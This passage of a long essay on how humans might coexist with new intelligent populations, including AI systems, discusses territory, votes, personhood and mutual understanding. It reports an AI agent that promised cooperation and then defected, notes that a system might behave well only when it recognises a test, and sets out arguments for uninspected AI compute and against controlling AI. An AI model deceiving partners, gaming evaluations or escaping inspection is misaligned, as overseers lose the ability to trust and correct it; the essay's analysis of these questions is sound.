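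A growing settlement also looks empty until late. Three doublings before it fills its land, seven-eighths of that land is still unused, and anyone who warned of a shortage would sound alarmist. This leaves 60 years to negotiate for the slow population but only three months for the fast one. Human parliaments often need longer than three months to ratify even a fisheries treaty.

Real populations don't double forever, because an environment can support only so many animals. Ecologists call this limit the carrying capacity, and Horta's argument uses it. As a population approaches the limit, its growth slows because fewer animals are born or more die. A talking population would see the shortage coming and could have fewer children. It could also ask its neighbours for more land or take it, as Čapek's newts do.

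An agreement could limit population growth in advance. A settlement that starts at 1% could last a thousand years only if its population grew by no more than about 0.46% a year. But someone would have to count the residents, and a government that needs its neighbour's permission for its people to have children is not fully self-governing. The residents could also fairly ask why the limit applied only to them. Donaldson and Kymlicka's plan at least limits human expansion, and a settlement agreement could limit expansion by both sides.

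A simpler approach would fix the territory and let the residents decide how many children to have. They would have a reason to limit their numbers because they would suffer the crowding themselves. This respects self-government better and needs less inspection, but all the pressure from a growing population would fall on the border. It would suit a population that doubled every 20 years much better than one that doubled every month, because the slower-growing one would have time to notice the crowding and change its habits.

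### What territory could mean for software

AI systems seem easy to settle separately because they don't need farmland, drinking water or air. A data centre could operate in a desert or, with enough effort, in orbit, where it would compete with humans for very little.

AI systems depend on humans to make their chips, run the power stations and repair the cooling systems. A population of AI systems with exclusive use of a building would be more like a tenant than a country as long as its neighbours controlled the electricity. Some human states are similarly dependent, though less so. South Africa surrounds Lesotho, and in 1986 it blockaded the border. Soldiers then overthrew Lesotho's government, although the country remained legally sovereign throughout. Its people could survive for a while on the food they had, whereas a program stops as soon as it loses power, though it may be unharmed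 when restarted.

Territory could instead mean a guaranteed amount of computing power, wherever the machines were. The AI systems would decide what to run on it and what rules to follow there, and humans would promise not to inspect or interrupt the work. This would be easier to arrange than a separate country and easier to spread over several places, so that no single government could switch everything off. But humans living near the machines would have to accept that they could not inspect them, even if they suspected the AI systems were planning an attack on humans.

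The growth of an AI population looks easier to control than that of an animal population, because each copy needs a machine to run on, so an agreement could count chips instead of copies. But programs become more efficient. If each chip could run twice as many copies every year, the same chips would run a hundred times as many after about 6.6 years. A limit on electricity would have the same problem. Humans probably care about how much the population can do, and neither chips nor megawatts measure that reliably.

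The border would also be hard to secure without cutting off trade. Ocean would have separated Frankenstein's creature from Europe, but a data centre connects to the rest of the world through a cable that carries both trade and escaping software. Cutting the cable would secure the border but leave the residents with almost nothing to exchange, since most of what they could sell is information. If the cable stayed open, a resident could cross in seconds, possibly leaving a copy behind. Inspectors could check what passed through, but they would have a great deal to read, and the residents might be better at hiding things than the inspectors were at finding them.

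A settlement of AI systems would become more fully independent if robots under its control could generate power, replace worn-out machines and eventually make chips. Humans could transfer these capabilities in stages, perhaps starting with power and leaving chip-making until last, because a settlement that could not make its own chips would still need good relations with its suppliers to replace them as they wore out.

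## Coexistence: sharing one society on negotiated terms

A separate settlement still has some dealings with its neighbours, at least to buy spare parts, but under negotiated coexistence the two populations live side by side.

Supporters of coexistence can point out that enclosure restricts movement, human law lets only humans write the rules, and a separate settlement needs land that may not exist. Under coexistence, both sides help write the rules, so each has a reason besides fear to keep them. Daily contact also gives individuals on each side customers, colleagues and perhaps friends whom they would lose in a fight. The drawback is that the two populations have to agree on far more than they would if they lived apart.

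### What the two sides would have to settle

Suppose a nocturnal talking species moves into a human port. It will want a secure right of residence first, because humans who can expel it can answer any complaint by threatening to do so. Humans will want to know whether that right covers relatives who arrive later and young not yet born.

The two species have to divide the docks, the fresh water and the electricity. Keeping different hours helps, since one can use the docks by day and the other by night, but humans also need quiet at night to sleep.

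They also need a court that both trust. From the fourteenth century until 1870, English law dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting a foreigner on trial ask for a jury that was half foreign. The judge and the law were still English, and all twelve jurors were human, so they could all recognise harms such as a broken arm or an unpaid debt. A panel drawn from two species would need a rule for ties, and each half might think the other had misunderstood the case.

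The two sides also need a way to change the terms, or a mistake made in the first year will be permanent. But if either side can reopen the terms at any time, neither can plan ahead. They could review the terms every ten years and keep the old ones in force until both accept new ones, though this favours whichever side prefers the old terms.

Representation is harder than any of this. The two populations must decide who speaks for each of them and how much each vote counts. Both decisions depend on what kind of members the newcomers are.

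### Citizens and denizens

Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory of animal rights has two grades of membership for animals that share a space with humans. Citizens are members of the society. Denizens, such as city pigeons, have a secure right to live there and be safe, but not the full rights and duties of citizens.

*Zoopolis* proposes citizenship for domesticated animals because humans bred them to depend on human society. The legal philosopher William Edmundson explains in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?* that these animals would have a duty of civility, so dogs should not lunge at people, and a duty to contribute, so oxen should pull loads. In return, the state would have to give them room to move and protect them better in natural disasters than animals that are not members of the society.

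Their 2025 book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*, develops the theory in two ways. The first concerns who can take part in politics. On Edmundson's reading of the earlier theory, trustees would have acted for the animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue in *Political Animals*, an essay summarising the new book, that many animals already practise politics among themselves. In one group of olive baboons, for example, tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant, and young males who joined from outside learned to behave the same way. The change outlasted all the original survivors.

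Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans and domesticated animals could practise politics together on a small scale, in what they call the agora, after the meeting place of ancient Greek cities. At some sanctuaries for former farm animals, people watch how cows, pigs, emus and turkeys use and share the land, and respond by enlarging a pond or planting more trees.

The other change is to separate sharing a society from sharing a place. Members of a society run things like health care and education together, while groups that only share a place need rules for it. In Kingston, Canada, coyotes, crows and beavers would be denizens of a commons whose boundaries followed rivers and woods instead of the city limits. The city could not build a highway that cut them off from food, but residents could still scare coyotes away from their dogs. One model is the Dish With One Spoon, a treaty tradition of the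 Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe, who governed themselves separately while caring for land they shared.

This distinction looks even more useful for a population that can talk. Coyotes can't agree to the rules of a commons, so humans would have to write them. Two talking populations could agree on rules for streets and water without agreeing about marriage, worship or how to raise their young.

In an online debate about the book held by the Global Citizenship Observatory (GlobalCit), a research network, Bauböck accepted that animals are political beings but doubted that they could be humans' political equals. A pig can influence where the pond goes, but it can't hold office or debate a budget, and larger governments in which it has no voice would decide the sanctuary's powers. He likes the idea of a commons for animals, but notes that among humans, denizenship has come to look like a problem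 unless it leads to citizenship. He also reports that another contributor, Paola Cavalieri, would rather humans supported animals' resistance than brought them into shared institutions. Bauböck thinks supporting resistance would be unproductive, because humans have so much power that only democratic majorities can improve animals' lives.

Edmundson doubts that citizenship would add anything for dogs. A trustee can protect someone who isn't a citizen, and if humans owe dogs special care because they bred them to be dependent, that history is enough to justify the care without citizenship. He also observes that a friendly American who has lived in London for years has no right to demand British nationality, and asks why a dog should have that right.

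Excluding a population from politics is harder to justify the better it can take part. Newcomers who can talk could debate a budget and choose their own representatives, which greatly weakens Bauböck's doubts about ability and Edmundson's case for trustees. They would also know that others made the laws they lived under, so Bauböck's point about human denizens would apply to them.

### The argument for artificial persons

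Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in detail that some future AI systems could have a claim to be let in. They start from a problem in John Rawls's book *Political Liberalism*. Free people will always disagree about religion and philosophy, so a fair society can't base citizenship on a doctrine that reasonable citizens may reject. Rawls bases it on two abilities, which he calls the moral powers:

- a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them
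- the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worthwhile.

Rawls counts anyone with two powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, as a full and equal member of society. Someone without the first can't be relied on to cooperate fairly, and without the second they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar then ask whether a sense of justice requires feelings. Understanding a principle and applying it to a case are intellectual tasks. Acting from a principle looks harder because it seems to need the right motive. But they think Rawls cares about motive because people who obey only while it suits them will stop when the balance of power changes. So the commitment needs to hold even when breaking it would be advantageous, and a system without feelings could have a commitment like that. Humans could test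 for it by checking whether the system acts the same way in simulations where it belongs to the majority as in those where it belongs to the minority.

A conception of the good does not have to be about feelings. Under Rawls's theory, an artist may care only about her work and not about her own happiness. An AI system might similarly devote itself to science, and income and freedom would help it do so. A sceptic could object that its makers trained these aims into it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that upbringing limits humans' aims too, and that humans still count because they can revise those aims.

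They see four possible responses to this conclusion:

- Revise Rawls's criterion by adding a requirement of sentience.
- Reject the criterion and base personhood on a more contested theory that can exclude such systems.
- Extend human rights and duties to artificial persons with only small changes.
- Rethink what persons owe one another when they are of such different kinds.

They argue against adding feelings to the criterion because feelings would contribute nothing to it. Suppose a system that has both powers gains as much feeling as a shrimp and does not change in any other way. Under the revised criterion, it would go from the moral standing of a chair to that of a citizen. Requiring a human level of feeling instead would threaten the standing of people who feel pleasure and pain only faintly. Rejecting the criterion would give up a basis for citizenship that people with different beliefs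 can share.

Extending human rights unchanged to the new persons would ignore how unusual they would be. They could split into copies, merge, restore themselves from a backup and live indefinitely. They might also not need human cooperation at all, whereas Rawls's theory assumes people who are roughly equal in power and depend on one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore tentatively prefer to rethink those rights.

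They make a good case that neither power requires feelings. The proposed test is less convincing, because a capable system might recognise that an election is simulated and behave well only for the test. They mention this problem in a note but set it aside. Their criterion may also be less neutral than they hope. Many reasonable citizens believe that nobody can wrong something that has no feelings, and these citizens would have to share power and wealth with such things because of a theory they reject.

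In Rethinking, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also raise the question that matters most for coexistence, which is whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or relate as separate peoples, under something like the principles Rawls proposed for dealings between nations. They also ask whether a human could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution, and whether an artificial person could opt in to the human one. They don't try to answer either question.

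Two constitutions would let each group have rights that suited it, such as protection against unauthorised copying for software. But American states that promised "separate but equal" schools gave Black children worse ones for decades, and whoever drafts two lists of rights may be tempted to do something similar. The comparison is imperfect because Black and white children needed the same things from a school, while humans and software would need some different rules. With a single constitution, unequal treatment would at least be easier to notice.

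### Personhood in pieces

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers for practical reasons and can split up. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether an AI system really is a person.

Leibo and colleagues model their approach on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property. She studied communities that shared resources such as irrigation systems, and found that they could often govern themselves. Ownership could also be divided, so that someone might have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. In the same way, Leibo and colleagues would allow "sanctionability without suffrage", so a court could punish an AI system that had no vote.

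Ships already have part of the bundle. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or halt its software, provided the system had a registered identity that the court could use to find it.

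Another system might need rights more than duties. They describe a family that spends decades consulting an AI trained on the diaries and messages of a dead matriarch. Her great-grandchildren might come to see it as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it.

The disagreement with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would matter in practice if a system with both moral powers asked for a vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that the system already had a claim to equal standing, whether or not humans found that convenient, though they leave open what that standing would involve. Leibo and colleagues would ask what purpose the vote would serve.

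The divisible view would be useful early in a negotiation, because the two sides could start with residence, contracts and access to the courts and leave voting until they knew each other better. But if humans alone choose which rights go in the bundle, they haven't negotiated anything, and they can take back whatever they gave. The view also offers humans little protection if newcomers come to outnumber them, because if the community decides who counts as a person, a newcomer majority could decide which rights it was useful for humans to have.

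### A request for one vote per member

Suppose a city with a million human voters admits 1,000 newcomers who ask for one vote each, an ordinary request among humans. These newcomers double in number every month, as software could with enough machines. After five months there are 32,000 of them, who could vote together to decide any election in which humans split 51 to 49. After ten months they are the majority. A population that doubled every 20 years would take 200 years to become the majority.

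With equal votes, humans would lose control of every law, including those that protect humans, once the newcomers outnumbered them. A constitution could slow the majority down, but a large enough majority can usually amend it. Humans who foresaw this would probably demand a limit on the newcomers' numbers before agreeing to these terms, so the newcomers would lose the freedom to reproduce.

Cleverer ways of counting voters don't help much. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes a being should have if it can copy itself at will and merge with its copies again. Such a being could split on the morning of an election and merge in the evening. Officials could count identical copies as one voter, but the being could then make each copy slightly different. They could also make newcomers wait 18 years to vote, as most humans do. That would give humans 18 years to prepare, but the electorate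 would then grow as fast as the population had.

If a company trains and runs the copies, it may in effect control their votes. Edmundson sees a related problem with giving districts extra seats for the animals living there. He compares this to the three-fifths compromise in the original US Constitution, which gave Southern states more seats for the people enslaved there.

The second arrangement gives each population half the seats in an assembly and requires a majority of each half to pass a law. Neither group can then gain power by growing in number. But after 20 months there would be about a billion newcomers, if they could find room, and each one's vote would count for a thousandth of a human's. Humans could no longer pass laws alone, even in an emergency, and a human who agreed with the newcomers could not vote with them.

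Power-sharing between human groups has a mixed record. Under the 1960 constitution of Cyprus, Turkish Cypriots were less than a fifth of the population but had 30% of the seats and a separate vote on taxes. They soon blocked tax laws to put pressure on the Greek Cypriot majority in other disputes. In November 1963 the president proposed abolishing the vetoes, and fighting broke out within weeks. Belgium has required separate majorities of Dutch and French speakers for some laws since 1970. It once went 541 days without a full government, but the two groups have not gone to war. Neither country closely matches the invented city, because Greece and Turkey each backed one side in Cyprus, and no group in either country could double its numbers in a month.

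The third arrangement makes the newcomers denizens, with secure homes, property and access to the courts but no vote. They would have no say in the laws that bound them and would lack the best means of defending their rights, which human voters could repeal. Humans would keep formal control but could no longer claim to govern by consent. After 20 months, the denizens would outnumber voters by about a thousand to one.

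In ancient Sparta, a subject people called the helots far outnumbered the citizens, who lived in fear of revolt. Spartans treated helots much worse than anyone proposes to treat denizens. Better treatment might well make a revolt less likely, but a ruling group so outnumbered would still find it hard to feel safe.

| Arrangement | What humans lose | What newcomers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Control of every law once they are outnumbered | Probably the freedom to reproduce, as the price of agreement |
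| Group seats with mutual vetoes | The power to pass urgent laws alone | Votes of equal weight, and more so as they multiply |
| Denizen status | Government by consent, and perhaps security | Any say in the laws that bind them |

For a population that grows this quickly, group seats look like the least bad choice, especially if the vetoes cover only a short list of shared matters such as water, power and public safety. A short list gives the two sides fewer chances to block each other. The distinction between sharing a society and sharing a place helps keep it short, because each population could run its own schools and family law.

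A list of terms that was too short would leave each side free to harm the other in ways it didn't cover. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) ran computer simulations in which too little governance could lead to domination and too much could suppress development. The results follow from the equations Chakraborty chose, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show where the right balance lies.

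Equal votes make much more sense for a population that doubles every 20 years. Two centuries is long enough for parties with members from both species to form, and by then the newcomers might no longer vote as a bloc.

### If humans lose predominance peacefully

Vetoes could protect humans' legal position but not their share of wealth or influence. A population that kept growing and working would probably predominate eventually. Some people think humans should accept this in the case of AI, provided it happens peacefully.

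They call a loss peaceful if humans keep their lives, property and rights while their share of money, prestige and decisions shrinks, perhaps to very little. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when landowning aristocrats lost their dominance as a class but many stayed rich or became richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

The moral part of the argument is that if an AI system has the kind of mind that entitles a human to freedom, equal treatment means not denying it freedom because it is made of silicon. Parents let their children grow up, become free and sometimes become powerful. Most people would be horrified if parents had a child genetically engineered to serve them and forcibly corrected any wish of its own, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips. Supporters of the argument think many plans for controlling AI treat it in much the same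 way. They accept that AI systems should gain freedoms gradually, since humans know far less about how they will turn out than about how children do.

A common reply is that children usually grow up to want worthwhile things, while an AI system might want only to calculate digits of pi. Supporters answer that advanced minds are more likely to have rich and varied aims. Neither side can be confident about the aims of systems that don't exist yet.

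A second reply is that if anyone can create more AI workers, their wages may fall to the cost of running them, and a government that paid each one a basic income could go bankrupt. Supporters point out that most freed slaves began with nothing too, yet gained some independence by working for wages. That is a fair answer about the AI systems, but humans would compete for the same jobs. Humans who owned land or shares might do well, as the aristocrats did, while those who lived by their wages could be much worse off.

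The comparison with aristocrats also makes the argument look stronger than it is. British landowners mostly kept their lives and much of their property, but revolutionaries in France and Russia killed or drove out many landowners. Even in Britain, the House of Lords gave up its permanent veto over laws in 1911, after the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords who would vote for the change. In later decades, inheritance taxes helped break up many great estates. British aristocrats also had the same bodily needs as the people around them, and humans could not count on sharing such needs with a non-human intelligence.

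The comparison with children has a different weakness, because it assumes that the new persons already exist. The parents of a grown woman can no longer decide whether to have her, but humans can still decide whether to create artificial persons, and how many. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar treat this as a separate question from the respect that existing persons are owed. Someone could therefore accept a peaceful loss of predominance to persons who already live among humans, and still oppose creating enough of them to bring it about. Humans would not have that choice with extraterrestrials who arrived uninvited.

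## How much mutual understanding an agreement needs

Any agreement between two species depends on both sides understanding its terms in roughly the same way. People who favour law or negotiation usually assume that enough talking will produce this understanding, and metalaw's founders assumed that every intelligent species reasons in much the same way. Supporters of enclosure doubt that the two sides would understand each other well enough. If they are right, a treaty could be worse than none, because each side would rely on promises that the other never knew it had made.

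Understanding has at least three levels, and part of this dispute comes from treating it as all or nothing. Two sides can coordinate on a signal, so that when one calls or gestures, the other responds as hoped. They can agree on an exchange, where each knows what it gives, what it gets and what counts as failing to deliver. Or they can agree on abstract terms, such as sovereignty or ownership, which have to cover cases nobody has thought of yet.

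An exchange can need little language. The Greek historian Herodotus describes Carthaginian merchants who laid out their goods on an African beach, lit a smoky fire and went back to their ships. The local people came down, put some gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants thought the gold was enough, they took it and left. Otherwise, they waited for more. Historians doubt that much trade ever worked this way. Such trade would be harder between species, because each would first have to find out what the other wanted.

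### Davidson's interpreter and Wittgenstein's lion

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that speakers can always find common ground. He started from a puzzle of his teacher W. V. O. Quine, in which a translator has to work out an unknown language using only what its speakers do and what happens around them (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

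Suppose a newcomer says "gavo" whenever it rains. The translator can conclude that "gavo" means "it is raining" only if the newcomer believes it is raining. If it thinks the sky is under attack, the word may mean something else. She can't work out what its words mean without knowing its beliefs, or work out its beliefs without knowing what its words mean.

Davidson's solution is for the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and, as far as the interpreter can judge, mostly true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Avramides stresses that Davidson considered it necessary. An interpreter who translated everything a speaker said as false would have no reason to trust the translation, or even to think that the speaker was using a language.

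If humans can interpret a population at all, they already agree with it about many things, such as where the river runs and what burns, and a treaty can refer to those. Davidson's principle also suggests that a translation is probably wrong if it has the other side agreeing to something absurd.

Two populations could agree on many facts about a river and still disagree about whether anyone can own it. Charitable interpretation could even hide that disagreement, because an interpreter who expects others to share her beliefs will tend to conclude that they do.

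Shared beliefs wouldn't guarantee shared values either. Humans and a sea-dwelling species might agree on how many fish there are and how many each side needs, and each might still want all of them. Kupperman's Throgs know that flaying hurts humans but don't think it matters. Davidson later argued that interpreters must find some shared values too, since a creature with no desires like ours would make no sense to us. Even if he was right, each side might apply those values only to itself, for example by loving its own young and caring nothing for the other's.

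Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to take the opposite view when he writes: "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Many commentators have found this absurd, since a talking lion could presumably ask for meat. Schroeder, in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, compares it with another remark, about people who leave someone feeling that he will never know what goes on inside them. Nearby, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country and still can't find his feet with its people. On this reading, humans could translate the lion's words but would not share enough of its life to see why it said them or what it would say next.

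Both sides of a treaty could then translate every clause correctly and still be astonished by how the other applied it. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs of the males they drove out. A lion might sincerely agree not to kill the young and never imagine that this included those cubs.

Davidson and Wittgenstein may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Davidson's argument works best for words about things both sides can see, while Wittgenstein's remark applies most strongly to words whose use depends on a way of life. A fishing treaty would need both kinds of words. The two sides can count fish together, but they may have very different ideas of a fair share.

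### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

In parts of Africa, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people smoke out the bees and open the nest, and the bird eats the wax they leave. Nobody trains the birds. Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique attract them with a call they learn from their elders, a loud trill and a grunt ("brrr-hm").

The biologist Claire Spottiswoode and the conservationists Keith and Colleen Begg tested whether this call makes a difference. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode and two Yao hunters made 72 searches of 15 minutes each while a loudspeaker played a sound every seven seconds. It played the call on some searches and ordinary human words or dove sounds on others, to check that the birds weren't simply responding to noise. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016)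 reports that the call raised the chance of getting a guide from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest with a bird's help from 17% to 54%.

Spottiswoode and Wood then tested whether the birds learn the local signal, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023). Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania whistle instead of trilling. The researchers played both signals, and human voices calling out names, in both countries. The table shows the share of searches on which a honeyguide offered to lead.

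| Sound played | Tanzania, where the Hadza live | Mozambique, where the Yao live |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Names | 26.1% | 50% |

The searches lasted twice as long in Tanzania, so the sounds are best compared within the same country. In each country, the local signal did much better than the foreign one. The researchers also found that none of the sounds faded faster in the foreign landscape than at home, so the birds had probably learned the signals their own neighbours use.

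Spottiswoode and Wood describe the signalling between honey hunters and honeyguides as a coordination game, in which hunter and bird both do best by using the same signal and neither gains by changing it alone. They estimate that a hunter in Hadza country would find 2.8 bees' nests an hour by whistling but only 1.2 by trilling. The signals can differ even between nearby villages. *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (Bukula, 2026) describes recordings of 131 hunters in 13 Mozambican villages. Calls differed more the farther apart the villages were, and hunters who moved seemed to adopt the calls of their new home.

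Yao hunters treat their partnership with honeyguides as an exchange of wax for directions. *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports that they reward the birds because they believe an unrewarded honeyguide will find them fewer nests or lead them to dangerous animals. The birds do sometimes lead people to other animals, but the study concludes that this is probably not a punishment. So the hunters believe they have a deal with penalties, though the birds may only be responding to a sound that often leads to wax.

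The arrangement between honeyguides and honey hunters still works, and University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) traces written accounts of it to 1588. The arrangement shows that a signal can be enough when both sides want different parts of the same nest and get them almost at once. We can learn little from it about a species that might ask for half the honey, or ask the hunters to leave some nests alone until next year.

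### Sperm whales

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Project CETI, a non-profit that hopes to translate them, has found much more structure in the codas than anyone had described before.

Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from a clan of sperm whales near Dominica. Earlier researchers had sorted these codas into 21 types. The new analysis found that the codas combine 18 rhythms with five tempos. A whale can also gradually lengthen or shorten its codas over a series, or add an extra click at the end of a coda.

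If whales used every combination, counting longer, shorter and unchanged as three options, they would have 18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540 codas. Each coda could then carry about nine bits of information, compared with four to five bits for 21 types. The whales regularly use at least 143 combinations. They also seem to notice the differences, because when two whales click at once, they match the length of each other's codas more closely than the types alone would predict.

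*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the frequencies within the clicks. It found two patterns, named *a* and *i* after human vowels. A follow-up, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), found further parallels with speech. For instance, *a* codas are generally longer than *i* codas, and a click at the edge of a coda sometimes matches the next coda instead of its own, much as neighbouring sounds blend when people talk.

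Luke Rendell, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, called the comparison of whale sounds to vowels "completely nonsense" in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. He said there was no evidence that the whales respond to the new pattern. Gašper Beguš, who led both studies, thinks the whales probably control the pattern, but he said in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* that nobody knows for certain whether it carries meaning.

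Sounds can have structure without having meaning. A piano sonata has rhythm, tempo and strict rules, but nobody could use one to propose a fishing limit. Codas seem to show which clan a whale belongs to, but researchers have not yet found one that refers to a thing or an event as a word does. To show that a coda meant "dive", researchers would have to play it to whales and see whether the whales dived more often than after a different coda. Sharma and colleagues did no such tests, and they warn that playing sounds to the whales could have lasting effects on a very vulnerable population.

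Correlations are easier to find. *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026) reports that Project CETI can already start to predict simple behaviour, such as diving, from the whales' sounds. Popular Science's *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* reports that codas get shorter near ships, so researchers can use coda length to predict whether a ship is there. The whales could be telling each other about the ship or just coping with the noise. Researchers can make the prediction without knowing which, just as someone listening to a recording of a crowded bar could tell that it was noisy without understanding a word.

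Sperm whales have a much richer communication system than honeyguides, but humans understand honeyguides better because experimenters have tested how the birds respond to a call. Humans have not yet reached even the signal level with sperm whales.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

The British and the Māori could talk to each other quite well, but they still disagreed for generations about what they had signed. In February 1840, William Hobson drafted a treaty between the British Crown and the Māori chiefs of New Zealand. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated it into Māori overnight. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, nearly all on copies in Māori.

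In the first article of the English text, the chiefs gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". The Māori text instead uses *kāwanatanga*, roughly "governorship", a word built from a Māori spelling of "governor". Many chiefs would have known it mainly from the Bible. The second article of the English text promised the chiefs undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text promised them *tino rangatiratanga*, the fullest chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasured things.

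A chief who relied on the Māori text could reasonably think that he was letting in a governor and keeping his own authority. Some had a further reason to think so, because a group of northern chiefs had declared their country independent in 1835 and used *rangatiratanga* for independence in the declaration's Māori title.

Davidson's check would have helped here. About 2,000 Europeans then lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori, so the British should have wondered whether the chiefs understood the treaty as the English text did, as handing supreme power to a small group of foreigners. Some historians suspect that Williams deliberately chose the milder word to get the chiefs to sign, which would make dishonesty as much of a problem as translation.

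The dispute has not been settled. In 1975, New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori claims against the Crown, and told it to apply the treaty's "principles" and consider both the English and Māori texts. In 2014, the tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown had sovereignty regardless of this finding.

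In 2024, David Seymour, the leader of the small ACT party, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill, under which parliament would define the principles and voters would confirm them in a referendum. He argued that the existing principles gave people unequal rights. Opponents objected that the Crown's side was rewriting an agreement without the other side's consent. Parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

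Williams spoke Māori well, and Māori had traded timber, flax and potatoes for tools and muskets for decades. The two sides understood each other's signals and simple exchanges but misunderstood abstract terms. Land sales fell in between, because a sale looks like a simple exchange but depends on what ownership means. Some Māori sellers seem to have thought they were only letting settlers use the land. Later governments also broke promises that both sides had understood, so better translation could not have prevented every grievance.

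The comparison is probably too hopeful, because two species might have fewer chances to discover that they had agreed to different things. Māori and Europeans married each other, learned each other's languages from childhood and later argued in the same courts, which helped reveal the differences.

### Fluent AI systems

AI systems trained on human writing remove most of the translation problem. Such a system could explain *rangatiratanga* in English and list the differences between the Māori and English texts of the Treaty of Waitangi. It is less clear whether the system would do what it says it will do.

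*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which two AI agents could message each other and chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one trial, an agent running on Google's Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents then did. In another, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. The researchers chose these trials as illustrations, so the trials show that an agent's actions can contradict its words, but not how often this happens.

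In a third trial, Claude used the word "cooperation" for a round in which both agents had defected. It may have misread the rules, or it may have meant something unusual by the word. This is Davidson's problem again, because an observer can't tell a strange belief from a strange meaning without more evidence, even when the speaker's English is perfect.

A promise can also fail because the speaker doesn't know what it can do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise things they have no means of delivering. An agent with no calendar, for instance, might promise to remind someone on Friday. It could understand the request perfectly and intend no deception, but still have no way to keep the promise.

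The philosopher Stokhof points out in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* that habitual liars get caught because what people say is tied to what they do, which they don't fully control. Someone who could completely separate their words from their actions would never be caught. Humans have faces, habits and old friends that help reveal their lies. An AI agent has fewer of these, so its partners have to rely more on a record of its choices.

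### What each option requires

Protective isolation can work with a signal alone. The arrows shot from North Sentinel are clear enough to keep most people away, though outsiders can't learn from them whether the islanders would accept a vaccine. Containment needs no agreement, but release in return for good conduct is an exchange, so those inside have to understand what conduct their keepers want and what they will get for it.

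Contracts also need an exchange, such as Salib and Goldstein's example of a vaccine for computing time. Enforcing a contract in court takes more mutual understanding, because a judge has to decide what counts as fraud or reasonable care. Metalaw takes the most, because it consists almost entirely of abstract terms such as equality, harm and self-determination, and two species would need to agree on these when they still understand little about each other.

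A separate settlement needs a border that both sides recognise, and a signal might be enough to establish one. Self-government requires more mutual understanding, as the Māori chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840 discovered. Negotiated coexistence could start with exchanges over docks and water, but it would soon lead to disputes about fairness, insult and representation.

Negotiators can sometimes replace an abstract term with a list of specific powers. Instead of using the word "sovereignty", a treaty could state who may tax whom, who tries a settler accused of theft and who may sell land. Discussing such a list at Waitangi would probably have quickly revealed that the English and Māori texts differed. No list covers everything, so the two sides also need to agree on who decides the cases it leaves out. If one side alone decides them, it has much of the power that "sovereignty"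 would have given it.

### Tests before a treaty

The honeyguide experiments are a good model for testing signals. Humans would send the agreed signal on some occasions and a similar but meaningless one on others, and check that only the agreed signal gets the agreed response. They would have to repeat the test in each community, since signals can differ from one village to the next.

For an exchange, the two sides could begin with small deals that neither would mind losing. After each deal, each side would separately state whether the other had delivered. If they disagree about a small deal, such as one for a basket of fish, they are not ready for a larger one, such as the use of a harbour.

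Abstract terms need two further tests. The easier one is to have a second translator, who has not seen the original, translate the treaty back into the original language. A back-translation of the Treaty of Waitangi would have read "governorship" where Hobson had written "sovereignty".

The other test uses invented cases. Each side privately decides whether an act would break the treaty and predicts the other side's answer. Someone guessing at random would get at least 18 out of 20 predictions right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so a high score would be good evidence of understanding. But a short test can easily miss a rare disagreement. If the two sides would judge one case in 20 differently, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases will include none of these disagreements. It takes 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Negotiators would do better to choose the cases where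 a misunderstanding could do the most harm.

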